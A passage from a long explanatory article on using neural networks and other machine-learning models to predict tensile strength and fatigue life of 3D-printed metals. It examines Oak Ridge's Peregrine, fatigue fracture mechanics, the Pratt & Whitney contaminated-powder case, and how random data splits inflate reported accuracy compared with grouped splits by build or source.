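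A convolutional segmentation network in Peregrine, Oak Ridge's software for monitoring printers, then assigns every pixel to one of eight categories. Loose powder and printed metal are the two normal categories. The others are streaks left by the blade, swollen edges, debris, areas of metal that stick up above the powder, soot, and excessive melting.

Experts labelled about 180 million pixels by hand to train the network. The pixels come from only 38 layers across 23 builds, and neighbouring pixels look much alike, so the data are less varied than their size suggests. On a held-back tenth of the data, the network found between 86% and 98.5% of the pixels in each fault category. It also raised many false alarms, with reported false-positive rates of 63% for blade streaks and 72% for excessive melting. This presumably means that most of the pixels it put in those categories belonged elsewhere.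 The labels describe only what the surface looks like. A bubbling surface suggests keyhole pores underneath, but the annotators did not check for them.

Next, the software divides the build into volumes measuring 1 × 1 × 3.5 mm, which the team calls super-voxels. Each is 70 layers deep and covers roughly 4,000 pixel positions. The software condenses the data for each super-voxel into 21 numbers. Some are averages of the segmentation results, such as how much of the volume showed soot. The rest describe the part's shape, the laser's path and the machine logs.

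A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 2,900 adjustable values, predicts one property from the 21 numbers. The team trained a separate network for each of four properties: yield strength, ultimate tensile strength, uniform elongation (the stretch up to the point of highest stress) and total elongation (at fracture). An average of 4.7 super-voxels overlapped each specimen's test section. The team made a prediction for each super-voxel and used the lowest for the specimen, a cautious choice because a specimen tends to break at its weakest point.

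The two-stage design reduces the number of specimens needed. The large segmentation network is trained on labelled pixels, which are much cheaper to produce than specimens are to cut out and break. The breaking tests only have to determine the few thousand values in the last stage. The method can't yet estimate strength during printing, because although segmentation takes under two seconds a layer, computing the 21 numbers took 12 to 19 hours per build, after printing had finished.

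### How large the errors were

The main result in the abstract is a 61% reduction in error for ultimate tensile strength, compared with an estimate made without any data from the build, which is the average of all the specimens. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which are in the same units as the property and give extra weight to large errors.

| Property | Model's error | Error if one always predicts the average | Scatter between near-identical specimens | Reduction in error | Reduction after the team subtracted the scatter |
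|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield strength | 24.7 MPa | 35.4 MPa | 16.6 MPa | 30% | 57% |
| Ultimate tensile strength | 38.3 MPa | 74.2 MPa | 15.6 MPa | 48% | 61% |
| Uniform elongation | 9.0 points | 16.1 points | 1.7 points | 44% | 49% |
| Total elongation | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 2.9 points | 40% | 46% |

The scatter comes from interior specimens of one block, printed at the best setting, where the steel should have been as uniform as possible. Their ultimate strengths still had a standard deviation of 15.6 MPa. Some of that is test error, such as from measuring the width of a tiny specimen with calipers. No model could predict this scatter, so even a perfect one would have an error of about 16 MPa.

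Accounting for this floor is reasonable, but the team simply subtracted it from both errors. That leaves 22.7 MPa (38.3 − 15.6) for the model and 58.6 MPa (74.2 − 15.6) for the average, a reduction of 61%. When errors are independent, their variances add, as in the earlier formula for the two kinds of uncertainty. The model's own share is therefore √(38.3² − 15.6²), or 35.0 MPa, against 72.5 MPa for the average, a reduction of 52%. The same correction lowers the figure for yield strength from 57% to about 42%. The team acknowledges that a more rigorous treatment of the error terms might improve the measure.

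The comparison with the average also somewhat favors the model. The average covers all 6,299 specimens, including steel that the team had deliberately spoiled, which widens the spread in strength that the model has to predict. A manufacturer knows which laser settings it used, so it could predict the average strength for those settings without taking photographs, and its error would be smaller than 74.2 MPa. For a factory that prints everything at one setting, the more useful question is how much the photographs improve that estimate.

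The model's R² for ultimate strength was about 0.73. That is lower than many of the scores reported from small datasets, but this model covered many more shapes and faults. Besides recognising the worst steel, it correctly predicted lower strength for thin walls with rough surfaces and for metal beside overhangs in maps of whole builds.

To find out which inputs mattered, the team retrained the networks on parts of the data. The error for ultimate strength was 38.3 MPa with all the inputs and 40.6 MPa with the segmented photographs alone. It was 73.5 MPa with only the machine logs and 76.3 MPa with only the part's shape and the laser path, so neither was much use without the photographs. Cutting the training data to a fifth raised the error by just 0.1 MPa, so the networks could have been trained on far fewer tests, at lower cost. The small difference also means that more specimens of the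 same kind would probably not have helped, and that the limit lies in the sensors, the 21 numbers or the small network.

For critical parts, the largest errors are more worrying than the average error. In one test group, 81% of the specimens were within about 38 MPa of the prediction, but a specimen from a block in build 5 broke at 280 MPa when the model had predicted 540 MPa. The block had ordinary laser settings. Eight other specimens from the same area were also unusually weak, and the technicians had not tested them one after another, so faulty testing is unlikely to explain the weakness. The model got all nine wrong, even those in its training data, because their sensor records looked like those of sound steel. *A Data-Driven Framework for Direct Local Tensile Property Prediction* does not explain why the specimens were weak.

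Other errors were on the safe side because the predictions were too low. For some specimens from build 3, taken from a part with a lot of soot around it, the model predicted strengths as low as 440 MPa, but the specimens broke at about 570 MPa. For the steel with unmelted gaps, the model correctly predicted low strength but gave nearly the same value everywhere, although the real values varied widely. The team doubts that any model could do better on this steel with these sensors.

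### How the team divided the specimens

For five-fold cross-validation, the team split the specimens at random into five groups, trained the networks on four, measured the error on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served once as the test. All the super-voxels from one specimen stayed in the same group, so the networks were never tested on a specimen that had supplied some of their training data.

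However, the random split mixed specimens from all five builds, and the team did not hold back a whole build for testing. A single block could yield 288 specimens, so a test specimen almost always had neighbours in the training data that came from a few millimetres away and shared its powder, laser settings and gas flow. Only 0.05% of the test super-voxels had a feature outside the range seen in training. The errors in the table therefore show how well the model interpolates within builds it was trained on, which is easier than predicting the strength of the next build.

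There was also no separate final test set. The team stopped training when the error on the held-back group levelled off, then reported the error on that same group. This probably made little difference, because the network was so small and there were so many specimens. The mixing of builds is the more serious limitation.

Testing on a new build would be difficult with these data, because each build had its own fault. If the team had left out build 2, for example, the model would have had to predict the effect of large unmelted gaps without having seen steel printed at that setting. A poor result could then come from the new build or from the new fault. The team plans to print fewer specimens per build across more builds, which would help separate the two causes. Other researchers can already try different splits of the data, because Scime, Joslin and colleagues (2023) published the photographs,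 laser paths, part shapes and test results in *A Co-Registered In-Situ and Ex-Situ Tensile Properties Dataset*.

### The missing weakest specimens

The team treated any specimen that broke below 50 MPa as a failed test and excluded it from the data. The lowest remaining result was 80 MPa, below the 480 MPa that a common US standard requires of ordinary 316L plate.

A rule like this makes sense because a tiny specimen can slip in the machine or bend while a technician mounts it, and the result then doesn't reflect the steel's properties. The empty range between 50 and 80 MPa also somewhat supports the rule. If real strengths had tailed off gradually towards zero, a few would probably have fallen in that range.

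But a specimen with a very large gap in the metal can also break at a very low load, and the rule cannot distinguish it from a botched test. Examining the broken surfaces could reveal the difference. Without that check, the rule may have removed some of the specimens that a safety engineer would most want the model to recognise.

The loss would hardly show in the average error. If six of the removed specimens, about one in a thousand, really had broken at 50 MPa and the model had predicted 500 MPa for each, the overall error would rise only from 38 to about 41 MPa, even though six very weak specimens had been rated as sound. The training method adds to the problem because it minimises the average absolute error, which the team notes may favour typical results over rare ones. They suggest giving rare conditions more weight, and say other measures may be needed to show how often the model misses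 rare but dangerous conditions.

### Other sensors, materials and machines

The 2023 study had no data from photodiodes, which measure light from the melt pool. Other researchers have predicted strength from such data. *An image-based transfer learning approach for using in situ processing data* (2024) describes tests on Ti-6Al-4V specimens from a different make of printer, three for each of 42 combinations of laser power and speed. The researchers arranged the photodiode readings as images, ran them through a network already trained on ordinary pictures, and fitted a formula to its output. The 2024 study reports an average accuracy of 98.7% and an R² of 0.89 for ultimate strength in cross-validation. R² is more informative because, when strengths vary little, a model can get within a few per cent of most of them just by predicting the average. Here too the results leave out the weakest metal,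 because 6 of the 126 specimens failed prematurely and the tensile tests covered only the other 120.

Two later studies extend this approach. *Geometry-informed multimodal variational autoencoder* adds shape information from the laser's scanning pattern to predict the properties of thin walls of different thicknesses. *Harnessing of in situ processing data to predict mechanical properties* (2026) applies transfer learning to the aluminium alloy AlSi10Mg and finds that combining several kinds of sensor data reduces the data and computing needed for accurate predictions.

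Oak Ridge National Laboratory says Peregrine now runs on more than 20 types of powder bed printer and has been licensed by more than 40 organisations. These figures are for the monitoring software, which finds visible faults, and not for the prediction of strength.

Even finding the faults takes new work on each machine. Hyer, Scime and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Advanced Sensors for In Situ Monitoring Toward Qualification of Nuclear-Relevant Components*, tested a newer version of the segmentation network that also uses near-infrared images, which show heat. They printed awkward shapes, such as unsupported arches and thin ledges, to provoke as many faults as possible. The network marked faults consistently from layer to layer on the Concept Laser M2, where it already had plenty of training. On a Renishaw AM400, where it had very little, it missed faults that inspectors later found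 in the finished parts. Hyer and colleagues say that a new machine typically needs several training builds before the results are reliable.

They also printed steel plates in eight sections, each with a different energy density, and used a neutron beam to measure the strain locked into the metal. The sections printed with the most energy had more visible faults and more strain. Hyer and colleagues take this as support for using fault maps to predict how the material will behave, but the evidence is weak because the higher energy could have caused both effects separately. The network also mislabelled part of one plate, where a lack of powder had left a hollow. It correctly marked the spreading as incomplete but also marked the hollow as raised metal.

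As of August 2025, Hyer and colleagues still described predicting mechanical properties from these newer sensors as future work. Oak Ridge has continued to publish data for it. *2025 Peregrine in-situ monitoring and training dataset for laser powder bed fusion* (Scime, Snow and colleagues, 2025) contains four builds and 37 hand-labelled layers from the M2 and a binder jet printer, which glues powder together instead of melting it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Peregrine releases new dataset for smarter 3D printing* describes another release, which combines visible and near-infrared images with X-ray scans of the printed parts. It also includes fatigue tests on specimens that the researchers had exposed to spatter, the fault that made little difference to tensile strength in 2023.

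## Can a neural network predict fatigue life?

Fatigue life is harder to predict than tensile strength because a fatigue crack usually starts at a single flaw. A test specimen's life depends largely on the size of that flaw and its distance from a highly stressed surface. A network can predict fatigue life well only if its inputs contain some information about the worst flaw.

Similar coupons can also have very different lives. *A defect-based physics-informed machine learning framework for fatigue finite life prediction* (Salvati, Tognan and colleagues, 2022) lists results for twelve coupons of the printed aluminium alloy AlSi10Mg. Two were printed upright with the same machine settings and tested under load cycles spanning 180 MPa. One lasted 11.4 million cycles and the other 237,000, a 48-fold difference. By comparison, the standard deviation of ultimate strength in Tay's titanium coupons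 was under 3% of the average. Because lives vary so much, researchers usually predict the logarithm of the number of cycles, log₁₀ N. An error of 0.3 on this scale means the prediction is wrong by a factor of two, and an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

The tests are slow as well. *Predicting Steel Fatigue Life from Micrographs Using Physics-Informed Deep Learning* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports 50 to 500 hours per specimen. At 50 cycles a second, ten million cycles take 56 hours. Laboratories stop many tests before the specimen breaks, and then know only that its life was longer than the test. *Physics-informed Hierarchical Learning for Defect Characterization and Fatigue Life Prediction* (Anyi, 2026) notes that a single organisation often has too little fatigue data to train a robust model. Most studies also load specimens in only one direction, whereas real parts often bear loads in several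 directions at once.

### How a flaw becomes a crack

Engineers can estimate the effect of a flaw without a neural network. They start from the stress intensity factor K, which measures how severe the stress is at the tip of a crack. For a small flaw, its range over one load cycle is

ΔK = Y × Δσ × √(π × √area)

where Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in the cycle. The Japanese engineer Yukitaka Murakami introduced √area as a measure of flaw size. It is the square root of the area of the flaw's shadow on a plane at right angles to the load, so a pore with a shadow of 10,000 square micrometres has a √area of 100 micrometres (µm). Y is 0.65 for a flaw at the surface and 0.5 for one deep inside, which makes the stress intensity 30% higher at the surface for the same flaw.

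The Paris law then gives the speed of the crack:

da/dN = C × (ΔK)ᵐ

Here, a is the crack length, N is the number of cycles, and C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material. For many metals, m is about 3.

A crack does not grow at all if ΔK is below a threshold. Murakami and Endo found that, for many metals and for flaws between 10 and 1,000 µm, the threshold depends on hardness and flaw size. For a surface flaw it is

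ΔK_th = 0.0033 × (HV + 120) × (√area)^(1/3)

where HV is the Vickers hardness, √area is in micrometres and the result is in MPa√m. Setting ΔK equal to the threshold gives the fatigue limit, the stress below which the crack should not grow to failure. For loads that push and pull equally, the limit is a peak stress of 1.43 × (HV + 120)/(√area)^(1/6).

The table applies these formulas to two surface flaws in a steel with a hardness of 200.

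| | Small flaw | Large flaw |
|---|---|---|
| √area | 100 µm | 400 µm |
| ΔK at a peak stress of 250 MPa | 5.8 MPa√m | 11.5 MPa√m |
| Threshold ΔK_th | 4.9 MPa√m | 7.8 MPa√m |
| Relative initial growth rate, with m = 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fatigue limit (peak stress) | 212 MPa | 169 MPa |

The large flaw has four times the √area of the small one, so its stress intensity is twice as high (√4 = 2). With a Paris exponent of 3, its crack initially grows 2³ = 8 times as fast. If both cracks must grow to many times their original size before the steel breaks, adding up the cycles under the Paris law gives the steel with the large flaw a little under half the life of the other. The lives differ by less than the initial growth rates because the crack from the small flaw speeds up as it lengthens, and eventually reaches the size at which the other crack started.

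The threshold can make a much bigger difference. At a peak stress of 190 MPa, the large flaw starts a crack that grows until the steel breaks, while the small flaw is harmless. So two coupons from the same build could differ in life by a factor of ten or more because one happened to contain a larger pore.

### A network trained on twelve coupons

Salvati and colleagues tried to combine these formulas with a neural network. Other researchers had already scanned the twelve aluminium coupons with X-rays and then broken them. For each coupon, the team chose the three pores with the highest stress intensity relative to the threshold. The network's 13 inputs were the stress range and each pore's √area, depth below the surface, roundness and diameter. Its output was the logarithm of the fatigue life.

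The team also fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales between this relative stress intensity and life, and used it in the loss:

L = w₁ (log N_pred − log N)² + w₂ Σ [1 − exp(−½((log N_pred − log Nᵢ*)/s)²)]

The first term is the usual squared error. In the second, Nᵢ* is the life that the line gives for pore i, and s is the scatter of the data about the line. For each pore, this penalty is zero when the prediction lies on the line and approaches 1 as the prediction moves far from it. Training therefore balances fitting the measured lives against staying close to the fracture-mechanics line.

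Salvati and colleagues held back different coupons in six rounds of testing and report that the penalty raised R² by about 83% compared with the same network without it. Since R² cannot exceed 1, the plain network's score was at most 0.55. That is poor for these data, because most of the variation in life comes from the different loads. A straight line with two adjustable values, using only the stress range, has an R² of about 0.68 when it predicts each coupon's life from the other eleven. The plain network had roughly 370 adjustable values and apparently made worse predictions.

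The network with the penalty probably did better than the line, but it is hard to say by how much. The team enlarged the network until R² reached about 0.9 on the training and test coupons together, so the test results influenced the design. For these twelve lives, an R² of 0.9 corresponds to a typical error of 0.44 in log₁₀ N, or a factor of nearly three in life.

The study also shows the limits of flaw measurements. In half the coupons, nobody could identify the pore that started the crack, even after the coupon broke. Plotting life against ΔK instead of stress increased the scatter about the line from 0.70 to 1.08 in log₁₀ N, and the scatter fell again only when the team accounted for the threshold. The coupons were not heat-treated, so internal stresses left from printing probably affected their lives too, and the network had no data on those stresses.

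### Larger datasets

*Probabilistic Machine Learning for preventing fatigue failures in Additively Manufactured SS316L* (Centola, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts fatigue life using only information a manufacturer normally has, without X-ray scans of the pores. The researchers collected 518 fatigue results for printed 316L steel from 17 articles, covering 51 combinations of conditions. The inputs were the five main printing settings, the heat and surface treatments, and the volume of metal under high stress. The network predicted a whole curve of life against stress and the scatter around it.

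Their method properly uses the data from unbroken coupons. For a coupon that broke, the loss depends on the probability density that the predicted curve gives to the measured life. For one that survived, it depends on the predicted probability of lasting at least as long as the test. A network trained on squared error would have to treat the end of the test as an unbroken coupon's life or leave out the strongest coupons.

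Centola and colleagues measure accuracy by log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the results that actually occurred. Curves fitted directly to the tests for each condition scored 132 in total, compared with −51 for the network. Averaged over the 518 results, the network gave a typical result about 30% less probability density than the direct fit did. This is respectable for a model that works from printing and treatment records, although most of the 518 results were in its training data. On two conditions that the team held back from training, the network scored 4.1 and −8.2, compared with 9.6 and −7.1 for the direct fits. It sometimes predicted the wrong slope and compensated with more scatter.

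The team also removed 32 of the original 550 results as outliers. Some may have been faulty tests or copying errors, but others may have been real early failures, like those of the weakest Oak Ridge specimens.

Several studies from 2026 report high accuracy, but their scores need careful reading. No public dataset pairs micrographs of steel with measured fatigue lives, so Chowdhury generated the images by computer and calculated the lives from a formula with some random scatter. The best network trained on these data predicted life with an error of 0.18 in log₁₀ N, a factor of 1.5. This shows that a network can recover the formula from pictures of cracks, pores and grains, but nobody has yet tested the network on real steel. Ali (2026), in *Machine learning framework for fatigue life prediction*, reports an R² of 0.932 for a network covering several printed alloys, using crystal structure,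 tensile properties and test conditions as inputs. As with Salvati's coupons, much of this score may come from the obvious effect of stress on life.

In *Physics-informed machine learning for high-cycle fatigue of AM Ti6Al4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a network to predict the stress that the titanium can bear for a desired life, rather than predicting life from stress. The network builds on Basquin's equation, in which life falls as a power of stress. Predicting stress helps near the fatigue limit, where the stress-life curve is almost flat and a tiny change in stress can determine whether the metal fails after a million cycles or never fails.

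Predicting a stress also makes the errors look smaller. In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, Boruah (2026) used gradient boosting, not a neural network, to predict the fatigue strength of 437 conventional steels from composition and heat treatment. The average error was 18 MPa on strengths between 225 and 1,190 MPa, with an R² of 0.976. Because life is so sensitive to stress, a model that predicts fatigue strength quite accurately can still be badly wrong about life.

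### The weakest part in ten thousand

All these scores describe typical coupons, and a rare early failure hardly changes them, as with the Oak Ridge steel. Suppose a network predicts log₁₀ N for 10,000 parts with a root-mean-square error of 0.300. If one more part lasts only a hundredth as long as predicted, its squared error is 4, which raises the overall error only to 0.301. Training the network to minimise the average error therefore does almost nothing to correct the prediction for that part.

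Average results can hide problems in larger groups too. Boruah built prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true fatigue strength 90% of the time. They contained it for 92% of the steels overall but only 76% of the strongest quarter.

A manufacturer cannot rely on testing alone to show that a part will rarely break early. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one part in ten thousand does so, it would need about 30,000 tests without an early failure. At 56 hours each, these tests would occupy one machine for about 190 years. Some researchers generate artificial data instead of running more tests. *High-Cycle Fatigue Life Prediction of Additive Manufacturing Inconel 718 Alloy* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to enlarge a set of fatigue results. Artificial data may help a network fit the pattern in the real results, but it contains no new evidence about flaws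 too rare to appear in the tested coupons.

Extreme-value statistics offer a more direct approach. An inspector examines many equal volumes of metal, records the √area of only the largest flaw in each, and fits a distribution to these maxima. A common choice is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that the largest flaw is no bigger than x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − λ)/δ))

The constant λ is the most common size of the largest flaw, and δ describes how widely that size varies. The formula can be turned round to give the flaw size for any chosen probability:

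x = λ + δy, with y = −ln(−ln F)

Suppose λ is 60 µm and δ is 12 µm for the metal in one coupon. In half the coupons, the largest flaw will be smaller than about 64 µm. In one coupon in ten thousand (F = 0.9999, y = 9.2), it will exceed 171 µm. If both flaws are at the surface, Murakami's formula gives the coupon with the larger one a fatigue limit about 15% lower. A part with ten times as much highly stressed metal as the coupon is like ten coupons, which adds δ × ln 10, or 28 µm, to the size of the largest flaw at any given probability. Tests on small coupons therefore tend to overestimate how well the metal will perform in a large part.

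A neural network can predict these extremes. In *Data driven topology optimization of AM parts accounting for process-affected fatigue performance*, Centola, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict the √area of the most dangerous flaw in printed Ti-6Al-4V from the printing settings, the powder size and y. They used the predicted flaw to set a stress limit for an aerospace bracket and had a program remove unnecessary metal. They checked the new shape by calculating whether its stress intensity stayed below the threshold, which is weaker evidence than breaking printed copies of the bracket would have been.

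For a car suspension arm in 316L steel, the same team used a network trained on more cautious fatigue curves. It predicts the stress that 90% of parts should survive for two million cycles, with 90% statistical confidence. This allows sensibly for ordinary scatter, but even if the prediction is right, one arm in ten could fail before two million cycles at that stress, and a critical part needs a far lower failure rate.

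Extreme-value statistics also depend on an assumption that may be impossible to test with the data. The Gumbel formula extrapolates from common flaws to rare ones, so it works only if both come from the same kind of process. A piece of foreign material in the powder belongs to a different population from ordinary gas pores. If such pieces occur in one volume in a thousand, an inspector who examines 20 volumes has a 98% chance of seeing none. The fitted curve may then match every measurement and still greatly underestimate the largest flaw.

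### Pratt & Whitney's contaminated powder

A rare flaw of this kind affected a large fleet of airliners. In July 2023 the US engine maker Pratt & Whitney disclosed that contamination had got into the metal powder for turbine discs made between late 2015 and the third quarter of 2021, according to AirInsight's *Material anomaly requires more Geared Turbofan inspections*. Manufacturers press and forge such discs from nickel-alloy powder rather than 3D printing them, and the case did not involve a neural network. The discs carry the turbine blades and spin at high speed, so a fatigue crack can make one burst.

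The first sign came in March 2020, more than four years after production of the affected powder began, when a disc in an older type of engine broke and fragments went through the cowling. Pratt & Whitney traced the failure to "an undetected subsurface material defect", as American Machinist reports. The company then looked for similar parts and identified 55 engines of a newer type, the PW1100G, that needed replacement discs.

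That search did not find the full extent of the problem. In December 2022 a compressor rotor in a PW1100G engine broke apart on an Airbus A320neo. The engine shut down and the pilots abandoned the take-off, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2024). *Pratt & Whitney says more frequent geared turbofan disk inspections needed* (Broderick, 2023) reported that by July 2023 the company was considering more frequent inspections for more than 1,000 engines.

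The manufacturer's analysis of the rotor found an anomaly in the metal like those that had prompted the earlier inspections. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2024), all the affected parts could fail "significantly earlier than previously determined". The original life limits had come from conventional engineering, but a neural network could have made the same mistake. If its training data had come from clean powder and none of its inputs recorded the contamination, it would have predicted a normal life for a contaminated disc.

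The FAA ordered airlines to inspect the discs and rotors with ultrasound and to replace them early. Airlines had to remove parts already past the new limits within 100 flights. The order follows the logic of damage tolerance, in which engineers assume that a part may already have a flaw and act before the flaw can grow to a dangerous size. The maintenance company Lufthansa Technik told the FAA that the ultrasonic method could not distinguish a crack from a harmless anomaly. The agency changed the final rule so that airlines must replace a part after any indication of a crack, even if the crack is unconfirmed.

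## Do reported accuracies hold for builds the model has not seen?

The gas flow, the age of the powder, the condition of the laser's optics and the heat treatment all vary a little between builds, and every coupon in a build shares them. Contaminated powder is an extreme case of this variation. A manufacturer needs to know how well a model will predict the strength of the next build, but many published scores come from test coupons that shared a build, or a source paper, with coupons in the training data.

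### Why a random split gives a low error

Suppose a factory prints many builds at one nominal setting. Coupons within a build vary with a standard deviation of 15 MPa, and the build averages vary with a standard deviation of 20 MPa. The developers pool all the coupons and hold back a random fifth as test data, so the training data include many coupons from the same build as almost every test coupon. If the model's inputs identify a coupon's build, the model can learn that build's average, and its test error falls to about 15 MPa.

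For a new build, the model has no such average to learn from. The best it can do is predict the average of all the earlier builds. Its error then includes both kinds of scatter, whose variances add:

√(15² + 20²) = 25 MPa

With only five builds in the training data, the error would be nearer 27 MPa, because the overall average would itself be uncertain.

| | Random split | New build |
|---|---|---|
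| Typical error | 15 MPa | 25 MPa |
| R² | 0.64 | 0 |
| Coupons more than 30 MPa weaker than predicted | 2% | 12% |

The settings never varied, so the model cannot have learned how they affect strength, despite its R² of 0.64. It has only memorised the averages of past builds.

The last row matters most for safety. A designer who trusted the 15 MPa figure might subtract 30 MPa from each prediction and expect about one coupon in 44 to fall below the result. In a new build, it would be closer to one in nine. The weak coupons would also be concentrated in certain builds. In about one build in 15, the average strength would be at least 30 MPa below the predictions, so half or more of the coupons would fall short.

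All this depends on the model being able to identify the build from its inputs. A machine number or powder lot can identify it, as can a combination of settings that the factory used only once, or camera images that were slightly brighter that day. If no input differs between builds, a random split gives the correct error, about 25 MPa. A random split may therefore lower the reported error more for models with more sensor data, apart from any real improvement in their predictions.

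The data used in *Comparison of Deterministic and Probabilistic Machine Learning Algorithms for Precise Dimensional Control* (Sanpui, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) show how this can happen. The paper's models predict how far the dimensions of printed plastic parts deviate from the design. The data cover 405 parts from nine builds of 45, with five measurements of each part. Sanpui and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the data, so the training set included, on average, about four-fifths of each build's measurements. The inputs included the printer hardware, the material and the part's position, which together could identify many of the builds.

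The deviations had a standard deviation of 180 micrometres. Sanpui and colleagues estimated that even an ideal model would have an error of about 50 micrometres, mostly because the process does not repeat exactly, and their best simple model came close to that. This is good evidence that the model can fill in missing measurements for those nine builds, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a tenth. The developers could test this better with the same data by training on eight builds, predicting the ninth, and repeating this for each build in turn.

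### Splitting by group

Data leakage occurs when a model has information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of small drones, applies this definition to flight recordings and notes that leakage can occur without exact duplicates. Similarly, one coupon can reveal a lot about another from the same build, even though the two are not duplicates. A grouped split prevents this leakage by keeping all the data from one group, such as a build, in either the training set or the test set.

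Which group to leave out of the training data depends on how the manufacturer will use the model. To predict the next build on a familiar printer, developers should leave out whole builds. For a new printer, they should leave out every build from one printer, and for a new alloy, every coupon of one alloy. A random split, like the one in the Oak Ridge study, suits a manufacturer that will still break a few coupons from every build and use the model to estimate the strength elsewhere in that build, because the training data will then include neighbours of the part.

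Some manufacturing researchers already split their data this way. *Video-Based Prediction of In-Flight Particle Characteristics in Atmospheric Plasma Spraying* (2026) describes a model that uses video to predict the temperature and speed of particles in a coating process. Each of the 63 spray runs had two videos, one from before spraying and one from after. When the researchers tested the model on a run, they kept both of its videos out of the training data, because training on one would have made the other unfairly easy to predict.

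Time can also cause leakage. If a laboratory takes six weeks to break its coupons, a model predicting today's build cannot have learned from last week's. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, recommends that tests reproduce this delay. It also warns against using the same test data repeatedly. Developers who try 50 versions of a model and report the best test score are partly reporting luck. In nested cross-validation, they choose a version using inner splits of the data, then measure its error on outer data that played no part in the choice. If the aim is to predict the properties of new builds, both the inner and outer splits should keep each build's data together.

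With grouped splits, the number of groups limits how precise the estimate can be. Suppose developers measure a standard deviation of 20 MPa between the averages of five builds. If build averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 12 to 57 MPa. If the same value came from 20 builds, the interval would run from 15 to 29 MPa. Testing more coupons from the same five builds would barely narrow it, so a research group with a fixed budget should print many builds with a few coupons in each.

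### MechProNet

Results from the same paper also form a group, because each laboratory has its own printer, powder supplier, way of cutting coupons and reporting habits. In *Mechanical Properties Prediction in Metal Additive Manufacturing Using Machine Learning*, Akbari, Kao and Barati Farimani (2022) combined many such groups into MechProNet, a large collection of test results on printed metals taken from more than 90 articles and 140 data sheets from printing companies. Its roughly 1,600 rows cover 68 metals, made by powder bed fusion or directed energy deposition with lasers, electron beams or electric arcs.

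The inputs include the alloy, its thermal properties, the machine type, the heat treatment and the specimen's print direction. The basic set also includes beam power and layer thickness, which most sources reported, but leaves out scan speed. The outputs are yield strength, ultimate tensile strength, stiffness, elongation, hardness and surface roughness. Few rows have all six, and 1,244 have a tensile strength.

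Akbari and colleagues shuffled the rows at random and used five-fold cross-validation. Random forests gave the best results for strength and elongation:

| Property | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Yield strength | 0.958 | 54 MPa |
| Ultimate tensile strength | 0.969 | 48 MPa |
| Elongation at break | 0.887 | 2.9 percentage points |

A row in the test data was rarely the only one from its source. The 1,244 tensile results came from at least 230 sources, an average of about five each. If a source has exactly five rows and one is in the test fold, each of the other four has about an 80% chance of being in the training data, so the chance that none is there is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. Rows from one data sheet may differ only in print direction or heat treatment, and the alloy, machine and layer thickness together can nearly identify the sheet. The forest could then base its predictions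 largely on similar rows from the same company.

The variety of metals also raises R². With an average error of 48 MPa, an R² of 0.969 implies that the strengths in the collection have a standard deviation of at least 270 MPa. Much of that spread presumably comes from the difference between soft aluminium alloys and hard steels, which an engineer could look up in a handbook. The average strength for each combination of alloy and heat treatment would be a more demanding baseline.

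An error of 48 MPa is large for a single well-controlled material. The standard deviation in Tay's printed titanium was about 30 MPa, so predicting the mean every time would give an average error of only about 24 MPa. The two figures differ partly because MechProNet covers many machines and treatments, whereas Tay's programme used one printer model and one treatment. But a manufacturer that has test results for its own process would probably gain little from the model's prediction.

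Akbari and colleagues also used R² to choose the inputs and tune the models. Since every row served as test data in one of the five rounds, they had no unused data left for a final check. The dataset has more than a thousand rows, so this reuse probably inflated the scores less than the shared sources did.

The scores support using the model for rough estimates when an engineer is choosing among familiar alloys and machines, before any testing. A random split does not test "extrapolating beyond experimental data points", which Akbari and colleagues list as one advantage of machine learning. To estimate the error for a laboratory or machine that the collection does not cover, they would have to train the model without whole sources and test it on those.

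In another field, *From fragmented data to actionable design* (2026) uses data from the literature to study how to turn waste plastic into more valuable products. It keeps all the experiments from one paper together whenever it holds data back for testing, because records from one laboratory share equipment and a style of reporting. Some outputs appeared in so few papers that R² became unstable, so the researchers added a second grouped split that spread those outputs more evenly.

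### How large the difference is

Researchers who predict the properties of manufactured items seldom report scores for both random and grouped splits, so the size of the gap between them is poorly known. Ge and colleagues reported both for their laser-made conductors, and the gap was only about one percentage point. But their model only had to sort the conductors by resistance, and it was tested on new process conditions on the same equipment, which is easier than testing it on a new machine.

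The problem is better known in the search for new materials, where researchers use models trained on known compounds to find better ones. *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) describes a project by Kauwe and colleagues, whose data contained the same compounds at many temperatures. A random split would have let the model estimate a compound's value at one temperature from its values at nearby temperatures, so they kept all the rows for each chemical formula together. According to the review, the scores would otherwise have been heavily overoptimistic. Neighbouring coupons in one build cause much the same problem.

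When materials have no obvious groups, developers can use leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, which Meredig and colleagues introduced. A program sorts the materials into clusters of similar ones, and developers hold back one cluster at a time. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a description of a company's commercial software for materials research, explains that this is often necessary because scientists tend to test many small variations on a few successful materials. A random test set therefore consists largely of near-copies of the training materials. The company sells tools for this kind of work, but its explanation agrees with the academic literature.

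Grouped scores also depend on how the developers form the groups. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues examined the effect of uneven cluster sizes in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) and recommended a modified version of the method. If one cluster contains most of the data, holding it back leaves little to train on, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Data grouped by build or by published paper doesn't need invented clusters, though these groups can be uneven too.

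Researchers in metal printing already knew about this. The review *Machine Learning for Materials Developments in Metals Additive Manufacturing* (2020) described leave-one-cluster-out testing two years before the MechProNet paper.

### Blind prediction contests

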